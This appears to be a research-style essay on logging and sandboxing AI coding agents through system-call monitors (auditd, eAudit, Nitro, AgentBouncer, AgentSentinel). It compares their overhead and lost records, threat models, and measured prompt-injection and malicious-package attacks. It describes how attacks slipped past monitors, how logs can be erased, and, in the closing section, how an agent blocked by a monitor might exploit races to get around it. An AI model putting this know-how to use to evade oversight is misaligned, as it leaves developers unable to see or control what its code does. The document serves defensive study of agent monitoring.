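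Blocking a facility is often the simplest way to close a gap, and it may be the best way if the facility is rarely used. Linux has a three-level setting for io_uring. By default, any process can use io_uring. At the middle level, only privileged processes and members of a chosen group can create new queues, and at the strictest level nobody can. Existing queues keep working at the middle level, so an administrator should change the setting before untrusted code starts.

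The middle level exists because some ordinary software relies on io_uring. In *Kernel call interface "io_uring"*, a discussion on openSUSE's user forum, one participant warned that disabling it would cause problems for Samba, which shares files over a network. The participant suggested putting Samba and the virtual machine software QEMU in the permitted group. A forum post is weak evidence of how many programs would fail, but a developer can more reliably check whether a project needs io_uring by running its tests with io_uring disabled.

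Refusing a call can also make a program less safe. Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD services that start with administrator privileges and then make a call to give them up, but never check whether it succeeded. If a sandbox refused that call, the service would keep running with full privileges. He recommends allowing calls that reduce a program's privileges, or ending the program if the policy can't permit the call. The error a program receives also matters. One Solaris tracing interface could only report a refused call as interrupted, so some programs retried it forever.

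Garfinkel prefers to give a program its own copy of a sensitive resource where possible, so that the program works normally but can't affect the original. The developer could do the same for tests that need Docker by running them in a virtual machine with its own Docker daemon and recording everything that happens inside it. The tests could then start their database as usual, and its processes would appear in the same log as the commands that requested them. Blocking Docker would make the tests fail, and giving them the host's Docker daemon would let them act through an unmonitored process.

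## The cost of tracing: slowdown, lost events and late records

Recording everything that happens in a virtual machine gives the developer a fuller log, but each record takes processor time, memory and disk space. A busy test suite can produce records faster than the recorder can store them, so the recorder has to slow the tests down or lose some records. Any records still in memory when something goes wrong may never reach the disk.

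### From a matching rule to the disk

Suppose the developer uses the audit subsystem, with a rule that logs every call to open or close a file. When a test opens `tests/data/dates.csv`, the record takes this route:

1. As the call finishes, the kernel compares it with the rules and finds a match.
2. The kernel assembles the log entry, which for an open call includes separate records for the call, the working directory and the path.
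3. It adds the records to a queue in kernel memory, and the test continues.
4. A kernel thread named `kauditd` takes records from the queue and sends them to auditd through a socket.
5. auditd writes them to its log file. It can also pass copies to plugins, such as an intrusion detector.
6. The operating system keeps the written data in memory for a while and copies it to the disk later, or when auditd requests this.

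According to *auditd.conf(5)*, auditd by default asks the kernel to flush the log to disk each time it has written a set number of records, and doesn't wait for the disk to finish. An administrator can make it update the disk at every write instead, which is slower but loses fewer records in a crash. auditd can store records exactly as the kernel sent them, or first translate user IDs, call numbers and network addresses into readable form.

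Processing audit records further takes more time. LAUREL is a plugin that rewrites auditd's records so that other software can read them more easily. In a benchmark by its developers that started many trivial processes, auditd and LAUREL together used about twice as much processor time as auditd alone.

Viswanath (2015), in *Linux audit performance impact*, gave a rough idea of how long the whole route can take. Viswanath worked for HP, which was considering the audit subsystem as a data source for an intrusion detector. The test program opened and closed the same file 50,000 times on a machine with one processor:

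| Set-up | Time |
|---|---|
| Auditing off | 0.25 s |
| Records sent to a plugin but not written to disk | 16.8 s |
| Records written to disk | 161.5 s |

The slowest run took 161 seconds, but the program used less than 9 seconds of processor time, so it spent most of the run waiting. Writing the records to disk made the test almost ten times slower than sending them to a plugin. Auditing with no rules loaded had only a minor effect. Steve Grubb, the author of several of the audit manual pages, replied that a call that matches a rule probably takes a slower path through the kernel. He suspected that open calls were among the slowest because they need several records and the kernel has to work out the file's path.

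Viswanath summarised the run without disk logging as a fall from 200,000 to 3,000 operations per second. The extra time per operation is

1/3,000 − 1/200,000 ≈ 0.00033 seconds,

or about 0.33 milliseconds. The message describes these operations as system calls, but the program makes an open call and a close call each time, so the 0.33 milliseconds covers two calls. If an agent's task opened 28,000 files and closed each one, logging would add about 9 seconds. If the task made 28,000 calls in total, half of them opens and half closes, it would add between 4 and 5 seconds. With the figures for disk logging, the same 28,000 calls would add about 45 seconds.

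These numbers are only an illustration. The machine ran a Linux kernel from 2009, and its single processor had to run the test program and auditd in turn. The program did nothing but open and close a file, so auditd had no quiet periods in which to catch up. An agent's task has many quiet periods, because the agent often waits for its language model. The agent also makes a mixture of calls, some of which need fewer records than an open or match no rule.

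### When the queue is full

Grubb warns in *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* that a burst of activity could exceed the kernel queue's default limit of 64. Viswanath's machine had a limit of 320.

When the queue reaches its limit, the kernel can make the calling process wait to give auditd a chance to empty the queue, according to *audit_set_backlog_wait_time(3)*. The default wait is 60 seconds. According to *audit_reset_backlog_wait_time_actual(3)*, the kernel also keeps a running total of the time that system calls have spent waiting for space, so an administrator can check whether logging is delaying programs. If there is no space left, a setting called the failure flag determines what the kernel does, according to Ubuntu's manual page for `auditctl`.

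A longer queue helps with short bursts, but not when the tests keep producing records faster than auditd can store them. If the tests produce *a* records per second, auditd stores *b* per second, and *a* is larger than *b*, an empty queue with room for *q* records fills in *q*/(*a* − *b*) seconds. If the tests produce 10,000 records per second, auditd stores 8,000 per second, and the queue holds 8,000, it fills in four seconds. After that, either the tests must slow to auditd's speed or a fifth of the new records are lost.

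Records can also be lost after they leave the kernel. auditd has a separate queue for its plugins, which holds 2,000 events by default, and the plugins miss new events when it is full. If auditd rotates its log files, it deletes the oldest to make room, and records pile up in the kernel while it does so. When the disk is full, auditd can carry on without storing anything, delete old logs or shut the computer down, depending on the administrator's settings. Shutting down stops every program so that none runs without being logged.

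*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dilemma between data integrity and efficiency. The paper points out that most recorders send every program's records through one central collector, so one very busy program affects all the others. If the overloaded collector drops records, it may drop those of a quiet program that an investigator cares about. If it takes more processor time instead, every program on the machine slows down. In the paper's tests, the recorder Sysdig dropped up to 90% of events, while recorders that tried to keep everything slowed other applications by up to 59.1% on average.

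NoDrop, a recorder built by Jiang and colleagues, gives each thread a separate buffer. When the buffer is full, the thread pauses its work and runs the code that stores its records, using its own share of processor time. A program that makes a huge number of calls therefore slows itself down and can't push out another program's records. Jiang and colleagues tested NoDrop on eight hardware configurations and found that applications had 6.58% more overhead on average than on Linux without auditing. With a very busy program running alongside them, three popular applications slowed by 4.0% on average.

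NoDrop puts its logging code inside the traced process, as do the fast interposers that need extra protection for their memory. It relies on a feature of Intel processors to isolate the memory that holds the logs, according to *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025).

### What four recorders lost

*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) measured slowdown and lost events together. It compared auditd and Sysdig with two research systems, CamFlow and ProvBPF, on a computer with a two-core Intel i7-6500U processor and 8 GB of memory. The research systems ran in a virtual machine on the same hardware because they needed particular kernel versions.

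Sekar and colleagues set auditd and Sysdig to record 80 system calls that deal with files, network connections, processes and descriptors. They logged all the arguments except the data that programs read or wrote. The two benchmarks were Postmark, which imitates a mail server and works with many files, and a shell script that runs `/bin/echo` repeatedly. They picked simple programs so that they would know in advance how many calls each would make and could count the missing records.

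| Recorder | Result on Postmark | Log from three minutes of Postmark | Records still in memory when the program stopped (Postmark / script) |
|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | No loss, about 8 times slower | 26 GB | 79,067 / 87,963 |
| Sysdig | Lost events until Postmark ran about 3 times slower | 9 GB | 51,955 / 70,164 |
| CamFlow | Lost about 66% | 41 GB | about 435,000 / 280,000 |
| ProvBPF | Lost about 98% | not measured | not measured |

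auditd also captured everything from the shell script, which ran about 5 times slower. To find out whether the other systems lost events because they couldn't keep up, Sekar and colleagues added pauses to the benchmarks. CamFlow captured everything only when the script ran 8 times slower and Postmark 16 times slower. It began to lose records when its logging process was using all of one processor core.

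A recorder that loses most of its events can appear to cause little slowdown. When Sekar and colleagues measured CamFlow's slowdown without adding pauses, their result roughly matched its developers' published figure, but CamFlow was dropping the vast majority of events. A published overhead therefore means little without the number of events lost in the same run.

Jiang and colleagues list auditd among the recorders that drop events under load, but Sekar and colleagues found that it slowed the programs and lost no events. Both can be right, because the result depends on the queue settings and on whether the kernel makes programs wait. Before relying on an auditd log, the developer should check these settings and run a test with a known number of calls.

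The logs also take up a lot of storage. On the Postmark benchmark, auditd's records averaged 850 bytes each and Sysdig's 175. Sysdig produced the smallest logs of the three tools, but Sekar and colleagues estimated that it would still fill more than 400 GB a day on a machine making system calls at a tenth of Postmark's rate.

### How eAudit handles more calls

Sekar and colleagues then built their own recorder, eAudit, which attaches eBPF programs to the tracepoints at the entry and exit of system calls. It keeps its records to an average of 17 bytes by using one byte for the event type, shortening timestamps and storing small numbers in as few bytes as possible. With all 12 cores of a newer machine busy, padding the records to about the size of Sysdig's slowed eAudit sharply and made it start losing data.

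Most of the remaining improvement comes from handling records in batches. An eBPF program normally sends data to a user-space process through a ring buffer, an area of memory shared by all the processor cores. On the 12-core machine, adding a message to this buffer took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the process that reads it took about 2.9. Doing both would add about 3.7 microseconds to every system call.

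eAudit first collects records in a small cache that belongs to one core, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. When the cache holds *p* records, eAudit moves them to the ring buffer as a single message, and it wakes the reading process only once every *w* messages. If *t*<sub>q</sub> is the time to add a message and *t*<sub>s</sub> the time to wake the process, the average per call is

*t*<sub>q</sub>/*p* + *t*<sub>s</sub>/(*pw*).

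With the default settings of *p* = 100 and *w* = 8, this is 0.8/100 + 2.9/800, or about 0.01 microseconds.

The drawback is that more records wait in memory. With *N* cores, up to *Np* records can be in the caches and another *wp* in the ring buffer, which makes (*N* + *w*)*p* in total, or 2,000 on the 12-core machine. Sekar and colleagues gave equal weight to speed and to a short backlog, so they looked for the *w* that minimises the product of the two expressions:

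(*t*<sub>q</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub>/*w*)(*N* + *w*).

The cache size *p* cancels out. Setting the derivative to zero gives *w* = √(*N t*<sub>s</sub>/*t*<sub>q</sub>), which is a little under 7 for this machine. The product hardly changes for *w* between 5 and 10, so they chose 8 for all machines.

eAudit doesn't hold back every record for a full batch. It immediately sends on calls that start a program, change a process's user identity or interfere with another process. Calls that create processes or rename files wait for at most a few others, and no record stays in a core's cache for longer than about 16 milliseconds.

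On the 12-core machine, eAudit lost no events in any of seven benchmarks, including one that made about 17 million calls per second. Its overhead on the original two benchmarks averaged 4.5%, measured as the recorder's processor time relative to the benchmark's. The benchmarks' running time increased by about 18% on average, or 5.8% without the three designed to make calls as fast as possible. Sekar and colleagues were measuring their own system, and they had used some of the same benchmarks to choose its settings.

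A complete log can still contain wrong file names because of the audit-to-use race. eAudit is exposed to this race because it attaches to system call tracepoints instead of LSM hooks. It uses tracepoints so that it can run without a rebuilt kernel on some Linux distributions, including Ubuntu, that did not enable eBPF programs on LSM hooks by default.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Zhao and colleagues ran the same seven benchmarks on a larger virtual machine with 36 logical cores, using 16 threads. eAudit lost between 0 and 4.9% of its log data. QuickLog2, a recorder based on auditd that also signs its records, lost between 31% and 98% and often crashed. Zhao and colleagues' own recorder, Nitro, lost at most 2.2%. Because Nitro competes with eAudit, they had an interest in finding faults with eAudit. But Sekar and colleagues had already warned that machines with more cores might need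 changes to eAudit's design.

In a 2026 comparison by Houssel and colleagues, who had no recorder of their own to promote, eAudit again lost no events. Its overhead was 5.9% on a network workload and 12% on a file workload. SPADE, which takes its data from auditd, lost 91–99% of events. CamFlow lost 95–96% in two workloads and none in the third, which started many processes.

The comparison slightly favors eAudit because SPADE and CamFlow build a provenance graph as they run, whereas eAudit only stores a stream of calls, leaving any graph to be built later. Building the graph may also explain why SPADE lost so many events when auditd alone had lost none in the earlier study. Postponing this work is an advantage for a developer who reads the log after the tests have finished.

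Houssel and colleagues also compared types of eBPF program that attach at the LSM hooks or to the kernel functions that call them. Each program recorded only one kind of event, such as the creation of a file, together with whether the kernel allowed it. The table gives the extra processor time:

| Type of eBPF program | Accepting network connections | Creating files | Creating processes |
|---|---|---|---|
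| LSM | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
| fentry/fexit (runs before and after a kernel function) | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
| kprobe (interrupts the processor at a kernel function) | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |

The LSM program has the lowest overhead because it needs only one attachment, while the others need two. It is also the most resistant to argument races, so developers whose systems support it don't have to choose between speed and accurate file names. A full recorder would have more overhead than anything in the table because it would need many kinds of event.

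The slowdown figures for Agent-Warden, the tool that marks files and processes descended from an agent, are not directly comparable with eAudit's 4.5% for 80 system calls, because Agent-Warden records process events and operations on ordinary files but no network connections, and Cui and colleagues give no count of lost events. They measured the slowdown while repeatedly starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files. On their faster machine, the average slowdowns were 0.2% and 1.1%, smaller than the variation between runs. On a slower ARM machine, the slowdown was 3.5%.

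Microsoft also replaced auditd with eBPF in the Linux version of Defender for Endpoint, its commercial security monitoring product, and dropped support for auditd as a source of additional events starting with version 101.2408.0000. Its reasons include lower overhead for file events, less memory use, fewer unwanted log entries and fewer conflicts with other applications' audit rules. Microsoft gives no measurements, so the change is better evidence of practical problems with auditd than of how much faster eBPF is.

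Microsoft lists a few combinations of Linux versions and other software on which the new eBPF sensor can make the kernel crash or hang. If a kernel doesn't support the sensor, Defender falls back to another source that still reports processes but can miss network sockets and file events such as renames and deletions. An administrator who only checks that Defender is running could overlook this gap.

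### Records that an intruder can erase

A program that gains administrator rights can stop the recorder and erase the records still in memory, which make up the log tampering window. Sending logs to a separate, protected computer saves only the records already sent. A sudden power failure could also erase the records still in memory.

Sekar and colleagues measured the window by stopping each benchmark at a random moment and counting the records that the recorder wrote afterwards. They averaged the counts over ten repetitions. With auditd, the window was about 79,000 records for Postmark and 88,000 for the shell script. They estimate that for the recorders they tested, such a backlog can represent up to about a second of activity, which also limits how quickly an automatic response could begin.

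eAudit's average window was 426 records when the benchmarks used one core and 1,007 when they used twelve. Sysdig's was about 35,000 and 188,000 in the same tests. Only about three or four of eAudit's waiting records were for the most important calls, because it sends those on first. Sekar and colleagues believe that this makes erasing the evidence of a break-in very difficult, but not impossible.

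Another approach is to make changes to the log detectable. Zhao and colleagues' recorder computes a tag, a short number that depends on the record, a secret key and the previous tag:

*T*<sub>i</sub> = Sign(*K*<sub>i</sub>, *M*<sub>i</sub>, *T*<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here *M*<sub>i</sub> is the record and *K*<sub>i</sub> the key. Nitro computes the tag in the kernel as soon as it creates the record, then immediately overwrites the key with a new one. An intruder who later takes control of the kernel finds only the current key, which can't be used to forge tags on earlier records. The auditor knows the starting key, so they can recompute the chain and check whether it produces the same final tag. Nitro also stores some intermediate tags encrypted, so that an intruder can't cut off the end of the log and replace the final tag with an older one.

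Signing reveals that someone has altered the log, but it can't bring back erased records. It also takes time, and when Zhao and colleagues added the same signing method to eAudit without redesigning the rest, the loss rose to between 10% and 52%. Nitro avoids much of this by giving each core its own key and tag, so cores can sign at the same time.

Some other recorders immediately write each record to special hardware, where software can't alter it. This removes the window for tampering, but according to Zhao and colleagues, the program has to wait for the hardware, which slows it considerably, and few ordinary or cloud computers have the equipment.

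### Logging fewer calls

A user of the audit mailing list turned on logging for every system call, copied an archive to the machine and found that auditd was using a lot of processor time. In *overhead of auditd*, Grubb (2019) replied that auditing every call by every program "will kill your system" and advised being selective.

Leaving out reads and writes usually saves the most. Sekar and colleagues cite earlier research in which these calls, together with opening and closing files, made up the overwhelming majority of system calls. If the developer keeps the open calls but drops the reads and writes, the log still records each file's name and whether the test requested write access, but not whether the test wrote anything or how much data it sent over a connection. With this log, Agent-Warden could still pass its marks between parent and child processes, but not to or from files, because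 that requires a record of a successful write or read.

Other omissions save less and can make the remaining records harder to interpret. If the log leaves out the calls that duplicate and close descriptors, a reader may not know which file a descriptor referred to at a given moment. Logging only successful calls shortens the log when programs search for files in many places, as they often do at startup, but it also hides attempts that the kernel refused.

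The developer can also limit logging to one container. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and used an LSM program to record only one of them. For a workload that started many processes, the overhead was 0.45% if the kernel ran the program only for the chosen container. It rose to 0.85% if the program ran for both and checked which container each event came from, and to 1.66% if it recorded everything and left the filtering to user space. Filtering earlier reduced the overhead, but an event that the kernel never recorded can't be recovered later.

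Removing only duplicate records is a milder way to reduce overhead. One version of Nitro discards a record if the same process made the same call with the same arguments less than a second earlier. This reduced its overhead by a further 34% on average. The log then records that a test contacted a server, but not how many times it retried within that second.

For the agent's test suite, a reasonable choice would be to log new processes, program starts, changes to descriptors, network connections, and calls that open, rename or delete files, all with their results. Leaving out reads and writes would keep the log manageable. If a test connected to an unexpected server, the developer would know which files the test had opened beforehand, but not how much data it had sent.

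## Which weaknesses matter when an AI agent wrote the code

How much a weakness in the monitor matters depends on why the code might do harm. If the agent's tests are merely careless, a log that omits reads and writes will usually be good enough. The same log is a poorer record of a package that steals data, and poorer still if the author designed the package to make the log wrong.

### Mistakes, attacks and deception

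Agent-written code can do harm because it is mistaken or reckless. A clean-up step in the test suite might delete the wrong folder because a variable is empty, or the agent might change a setting outside the project to make a test pass. In both cases the harm is a side effect of doing the task, and the agent isn't trying to hide anything from the monitor.

An outside attacker may also steer the code by hiding instructions in a web page or bug report that the agent reads (prompt injection), or by putting harmful code in a package that the agent installs. The attacker wants a particular result, such as a copy of the developer's private keys, and does not try to interfere with the monitor.

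Finally, the code may be meant to mislead the monitor, whether the intent comes from the agent's language model or from an outsider. A poisoned package counts as misleading code if its author designed it to make the log wrong, and as steered code if the author ignored the monitor.

### What the designers of three monitors assume

Designers of monitors for agents differ over which weaknesses to expect. Wang and Zheng assume that code running in Sandlock may come from an attacker or read data that an attacker controls. They trust the kernel, Sandlock's supervisor and the software that runs the agent. They don't consider flaws in the kernel, and they recommend a small virtual machine when customers who might attack one another share a computer.

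To enforce its memory limit, Sandlock's supervisor adds up the memory that a program requests through system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code that takes too much by accident, but they regard the kernel's own resource controls as stronger against hostile code that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

Cui and colleagues are the most pessimistic of the three. Their model for Agent-Warden treats even the software that runs the agent as untrusted, and the main threat is an attempt to escape observation. They describe scripts that finish before an application's own logging can record them, and helper processes that detach from the agent and outlive it. But they acknowledge that their tool cannot detect io_uring requests, mapped files or information passed through timing. Although their model allows for deception, they tested the tool on a predetermined chain of events,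 and their evidence concerns code that acts through ordinary files and processes.

Worrying process behaviour is also common in honest work. Builds start large numbers of short-lived processes, and test suites often leave a server running in the background. A monitor that can follow these processes is useful whatever their purpose.

*AgentBouncer*, by Joos and Pradel, takes a milder view of the agent. They trust the user, the agent's software, the installed system tools and the language model's provider. They don't consider the model malicious, but they expect it to hold false beliefs, sometimes misbehave and fall for manipulation. The attacker can influence the agent's prompt, its tools, the machine it works on and the project it edits. These assumptions cover both the agent's own mistakes and code that an attacker steers it into writing. To protect the monitor, they run it in a separate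 container from the agent's tools.

Pirch and colleagues compare an AI agent to an operating system in which the language model takes the place of the user, "an untrusted actor whose actions must be mediated". Anderson's panel made the same assumption about human users in 1972. Under this assumption, the monitor's designer doesn't have to guess the model's intentions, but the monitor has to withstand deception as well as mistakes.

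### The weaknesses case by case

The entries in this table are judgements based on the published findings, not measured frequencies.

| Weakness | Mistaken or reckless code | Code steered by someone else | Code meant to mislead the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument changes between the monitor's reading and the kernel's | Rare accident | Rare accident | Serious, because the false entry can look plausible |
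| A directory, link or descriptor changes during a call | Occasional, mainly in parallel tests | Occasional | Serious |
| The arguments don't show the effect | Common | Common, and can hide the attack | Serious |
| An effect produces no intercepted call | Common in projects that use containers or mapped files | Common, and can hide the attack | Serious |
| The recorder slows the program or loses records | Possible in any large build | Possible in any large build | Serious if records are lost |
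| Records are still in memory | Lost in a crash | Lost in a crash, or erased by an intruder with administrator rights | Serious if the code gains administrator rights |

A monitor that misreads effects can raise false alarms about harmless code. Many commands that list files open `/etc/passwd` to turn user numbers into names, which a monitor can mistake for snooping. In Joos and Pradel's attack runs, refusals of this request made up 79% of AgentBouncer's false alarms. These refusals did little damage because the commands show the number when they can't find the name.

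Attacks can also look ordinary. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares harmless agent sessions with sessions containing one of 17 kinds of attack, 4,047 sessions in total. Each ran in its own container under strace, a tracing tool that uses ptrace, and the average session produced about 3,500 events. Even on the system call features that best distinguished the two groups, the median attack session matched the median harmless one. The groups differed only in their most extreme sessions, roughly the top tenth.

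Falco's standard rules, which its developers wrote for servers, did little better than guessing. King and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random attack session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Falco's rules scored 0.57. A small language model that King and colleagues trained on system call records scored 0.92, even on families of attack missing from its training data.

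System calls helped most when the agent's messages contained no sign of the attack. For attacks that secretly copied credentials into a log file, detectors that used system calls averaged 0.98, while detectors that used the agent's messages and tool descriptions averaged 0.59. For attacks that planted a misleading reference in documents the agent retrieved, the system-call detectors averaged 0.70 and the message-based detectors 0.91, because these attacks affected only text and produced no distinctive system calls. King and colleagues assume throughout that nobody tampers with the recorder, and leave agents that might do so to future work.

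Gaps in coverage can also occur without an attacker. The log of the test process misses a database started through Docker, whether or not the tests are malicious. The developer can usually fill the gap by rerunning harmless tests with different logging, but a poisoned package may have sent the private keys away by then.

Whether a monitor is overloaded depends on how much work it has to do. AgentBouncer had to decide on an average of 28,167 requests per coding task, or about 260 per second. eAudit has kept up with far higher rates, but a build makes its calls in bursts, so the peak rate is higher than the average.

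### Why exploiting a race usually takes intent

Races between the monitor and the kernel are different, because two things have to happen together before one can hide any harm:

1. Something other than the calling thread must change the argument between the monitor's reading and the kernel's.
2. The two values must differ in a way that matters. To get a forbidden file past a sandbox, the monitor must see a permitted path and the kernel a forbidden one. To mislead a log's reader, the recorded path must look harmless and the real one must not.

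Ordinary code has good reason not to change a path during its own open call, because the program then can't know which file it will get, even with no monitor present. Programmers treat this as a bug. If it happens anyway, both paths will probably belong to the project, and the log entry will be wrong but won't hide anything important. A false entry that hides the theft of a private key is therefore much more likely to be deliberate.

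This reasoning is strongest for system call arguments stored in a program's memory. It is weaker for directories, links and file descriptors, because honest programs routinely change those. For example, two tests that share a temporary folder can each replace a file the other is about to open, even if neither test has an obvious mistake. The reasoning also relies on how people normally write programs, so a count of accidental races in agents' work would be better evidence.

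Other weaknesses happen every time, without any such coincidence. For example, a recorder may miss all work done through Docker, or a log may omit the contents of every write. A developer who mainly fears mistakes should therefore improve coverage and interpretation before worrying about argument races.

### Code that the agent did not write

Even if exploiting a race takes intent, that intent could come from an attacker who wrote a package the agent runs. Wang and Zheng point out that agents routinely run package scripts, build steps and plugins that no person has reviewed. A single task may install packages, run tests and download files dozens of times a minute.

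A lot of this code is available. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer over a million skills, which are instructions for how an agent should do a task, sometimes bundled with programs. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. King and colleagues cite a directory of more than 20,000 third-party servers that provide tools to agents.

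The objection is right about who might exploit a race, but an attacker doesn't need one if the monitor would misinterpret the attack anyway. Experiments with steered code suggest that monitors do misinterpret attacks. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a monitor that applies fixed rules to an agent's system calls. Its developers tested it on 50 runs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In the runs with an attack, a skill directed the agent to a malicious script. The rules caught every successful attack that stole or destroyed data, installed malware or overloaded a service.

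In every attack that AgentSpy missed, the script added an attacker's server to the places where Git, the project's version control system, could send code. The agent never sent anything there, so the run contained a small change to a settings file and no theft. The record of system calls was accurate, but the attacks went undetected because their effect was delayed.

### How AgentBouncer decides

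AgentBouncer is the most thorough published attempt to stop steered code by checking its system calls. It works like a modern Janus with a language model to handle requests that no fixed rule covers:

1. When the agent starts a tool, AgentBouncer receives the user's task, the details of the tool call and the agent's stated reason for making it.
2. The kernel holds each relevant system call and passes it to AgentBouncer. The monitor reduces the call to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write.
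3. AgentBouncer looks for a decision it has already made on the same request during this task. It then checks a fixed list of 60 permissions, which cover things like system programs and shared libraries. Last, it checks whether the language model has approved a whole folder that contains the file.
4. If none of these settles the matter, the language model judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It refuses anything unsafe. The less necessary a request seems, the more certain the model must be of its safety.
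5. If AgentBouncer refuses the call, the program gets a permission error and can continue. The agent later receives a note about the refusal.

The same system call can have different outcomes depending on the context in step 4. For example, adding a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs when the user opens a shell, is reasonable if the user asked to change the shell's settings but suspicious if they asked to change the project's documentation.

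A network proxy handles outgoing requests. At the system call level, AgentBouncer permits connections only to the proxy and to programs on the same machine. The proxy decrypts web requests, so the language model receives their addresses and contents and can distinguish downloading a package from posting a private file to a stranger's server.

The shortcuts in step 3 make the design practical. Of the 28,167 decisions in an average task, the fixed list settled 96.69% and the stored decisions 3.28%, leaving only 7.8 for the language model to judge. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending nearly every decision to the model would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. With the shortcuts, the model's judgements took about 25 seconds and cost less than half a cent.

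### The test with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel started with 85 harmful goals, such as deleting system files, stealing data or giving an attacker remote control of the machine. They paired each goal with a real programming task from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of reported software problems with hidden tests to check the solutions. They tried each goal in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks. The agent, mini-swe-agent, can run any shell command and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its language model. AgentBouncer used the same model to make its decisions. All attacks ran in isolated containers with decoy files.

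For comparison, they ran the same attacks against other defences. One was the monitor that Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSentinel*, designed for agents that control a computer. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

| How the attack reached the agent | No defence | AgentSentinel | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the task description | 97.65% | 16.47% | 12.94% |
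| A tool that secretly did more than it advertised | 100% | 50.59% | 7.06% |
| A script on the machine, with an instruction to run it | 100% | 25.88% | 15.29% |
| Code in the project that ran with its tests or on import | 100% | 42.35% | 7.06% |
| All 340 attacks | 99.41% | 33.82% | 10.59% |

The attack through the project's own code is the closest to the developer's situation. The agent runs the test suite, which contains a harmful script. In the agent's messages, this appears as an ordinary command to run tests. Drift, a defence that reads only those messages, stopped none of these attacks, whereas AgentBouncer stopped 93% of them.

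AgentBouncer did this without making the agent noticeably worse at programming. When no attack was under way, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. AgentBouncer refused at least one harmless request in 3.42% of the agent's legitimate tool calls, but only 0.25% of those tool calls failed as a result.

It did slow the agent down. The average task without an attack took 108 seconds instead of 60. The language model's judgements account for about half of the increase. Holding and passing on the other 28,000 or so calls probably accounts for much of the rest.

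The language model was also necessary. When Joos and Pradel removed it and refused everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks because it couldn't write to the project's files. A developer could add the project's folder to the list, and Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for predictable tasks. But they argue that any fixed list will be too strict or too loose for varied tasks.

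### The attacks that still succeeded

Thirty-six attacks got past AgentBouncer, and most of them consisted of requests that looked harmless on their own. For example, some only read a file that might be sensitive. The language model was more likely to allow such a request if the attacker's instruction had presented it as part of the task. Attacks with such an instruction succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the others.

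Of the 20 attacks that tried to write to `~/.bashrc`, 5 succeeded. The language model saw which file the program would change, but not what it would write. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the model the text to be written. They also warn that steps with delayed effects may look safe.

Two attacks succeeded because of stored decisions. In one, the model had approved a harmless read and extended the permission to all of `/sys`, a directory of kernel information. The attack later used that permission to read a kernel setting. The setting contained only a memory size, so reading it did little harm, but the permission also covered files the model had never evaluated.

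Joos and Pradel point out that a stored decision can also go out of date if the file changes. This resembles a check-to-use race, but the gap can last for the rest of the task, and the file can change without an attacker because coding agents often rewrite their own scripts. The damage is limited because a changed script must still make new requests to do harm, and AgentBouncer checks those too.

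The results are good evidence about steered code but weaker evidence about deception, because the attacks aimed to harm the machine, its data or other people rather than to mislead the monitor. Joos and Pradel offer no formal guarantee and recommend combining AgentBouncer with restricted permissions and auditing.

### Stopping a process after the event

AgentSentinel did worse in this test partly because it can act too late. In Joos and Pradel's example, the agent calls a tool named `validate_patch`, which checks a change to the code but also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file of group passwords. AgentSentinel correctly classified the deletion as harmful, but killed the process only after the file was gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent then finished its task.

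In 24 attacks, the full harm occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the process. In another 37, part of the harm occurred. In one of those, the attacker's server received a request with stolen data, but the contents were cut short.

Hu and colleagues describe their own system differently, writing that AgentSentinel suspends sensitive operations until an audit is complete. However, in their detailed description, 16 probes log events as they observe them, and a probe can then suspend or kill the process responsible. Hu and colleagues also accept that some effects may occur before the process ends. The two accounts are consistent if suspending the process sometimes comes too late to stop the operation itself. Even a short delay is too long to prevent a file deletion, which takes a single call.

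AgentSentinel also had less information, since it received the destination of a connection but not the web address or contents. It classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, while AgentBouncer did so in 2. Of 20 attacks that tried to kill another process, 16 succeeded because killing an unrelated background process produced no event for AgentSentinel to check. None of these failures involved a race over a system call argument.

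AgentSentinel also limits the time it spends auditing each process, because the agent's tool may time out if checks take too long. Hu and colleagues set the limit at 110 seconds in their tests. Once a process exceeds it, AgentSentinel keeps logging the process but no longer stops it. A long, busy build could reach the limit without doing anything wrong.

Hu and colleagues report an average success rate of 79.6% for their defence on their own set of 60 attack scenarios. This figure isn't directly comparable with Joos and Pradel's result because the attacks and language models were different. Joos and Pradel also had an interest in showing that their system was better, though the deleted files are hard to dispute.

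The delay matters only to a monitor that is supposed to prevent the deletion. A log of the test suite can record it afterwards.

### Models that know about the weaknesses

A second objection is that the language model itself could, in principle, write code that exploits a race described in Garfinkel's and Watson's papers, without any outside attacker. The papers are public, so a capable model may well have learned about these races.

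Knowing a monitor's weaknesses doesn't by itself give the model a reason to exploit them. If the monitor only logs the tests, an agent that is just trying to make them pass gains nothing by making the log wrong. But a monitor that refuses requests can create a reason. If it blocks a connection the agent needs, getting around it would help the agent finish the task. The agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone, by treating the refusal as another technical problem, and its reckless code would then behave much like code meant to mislead.

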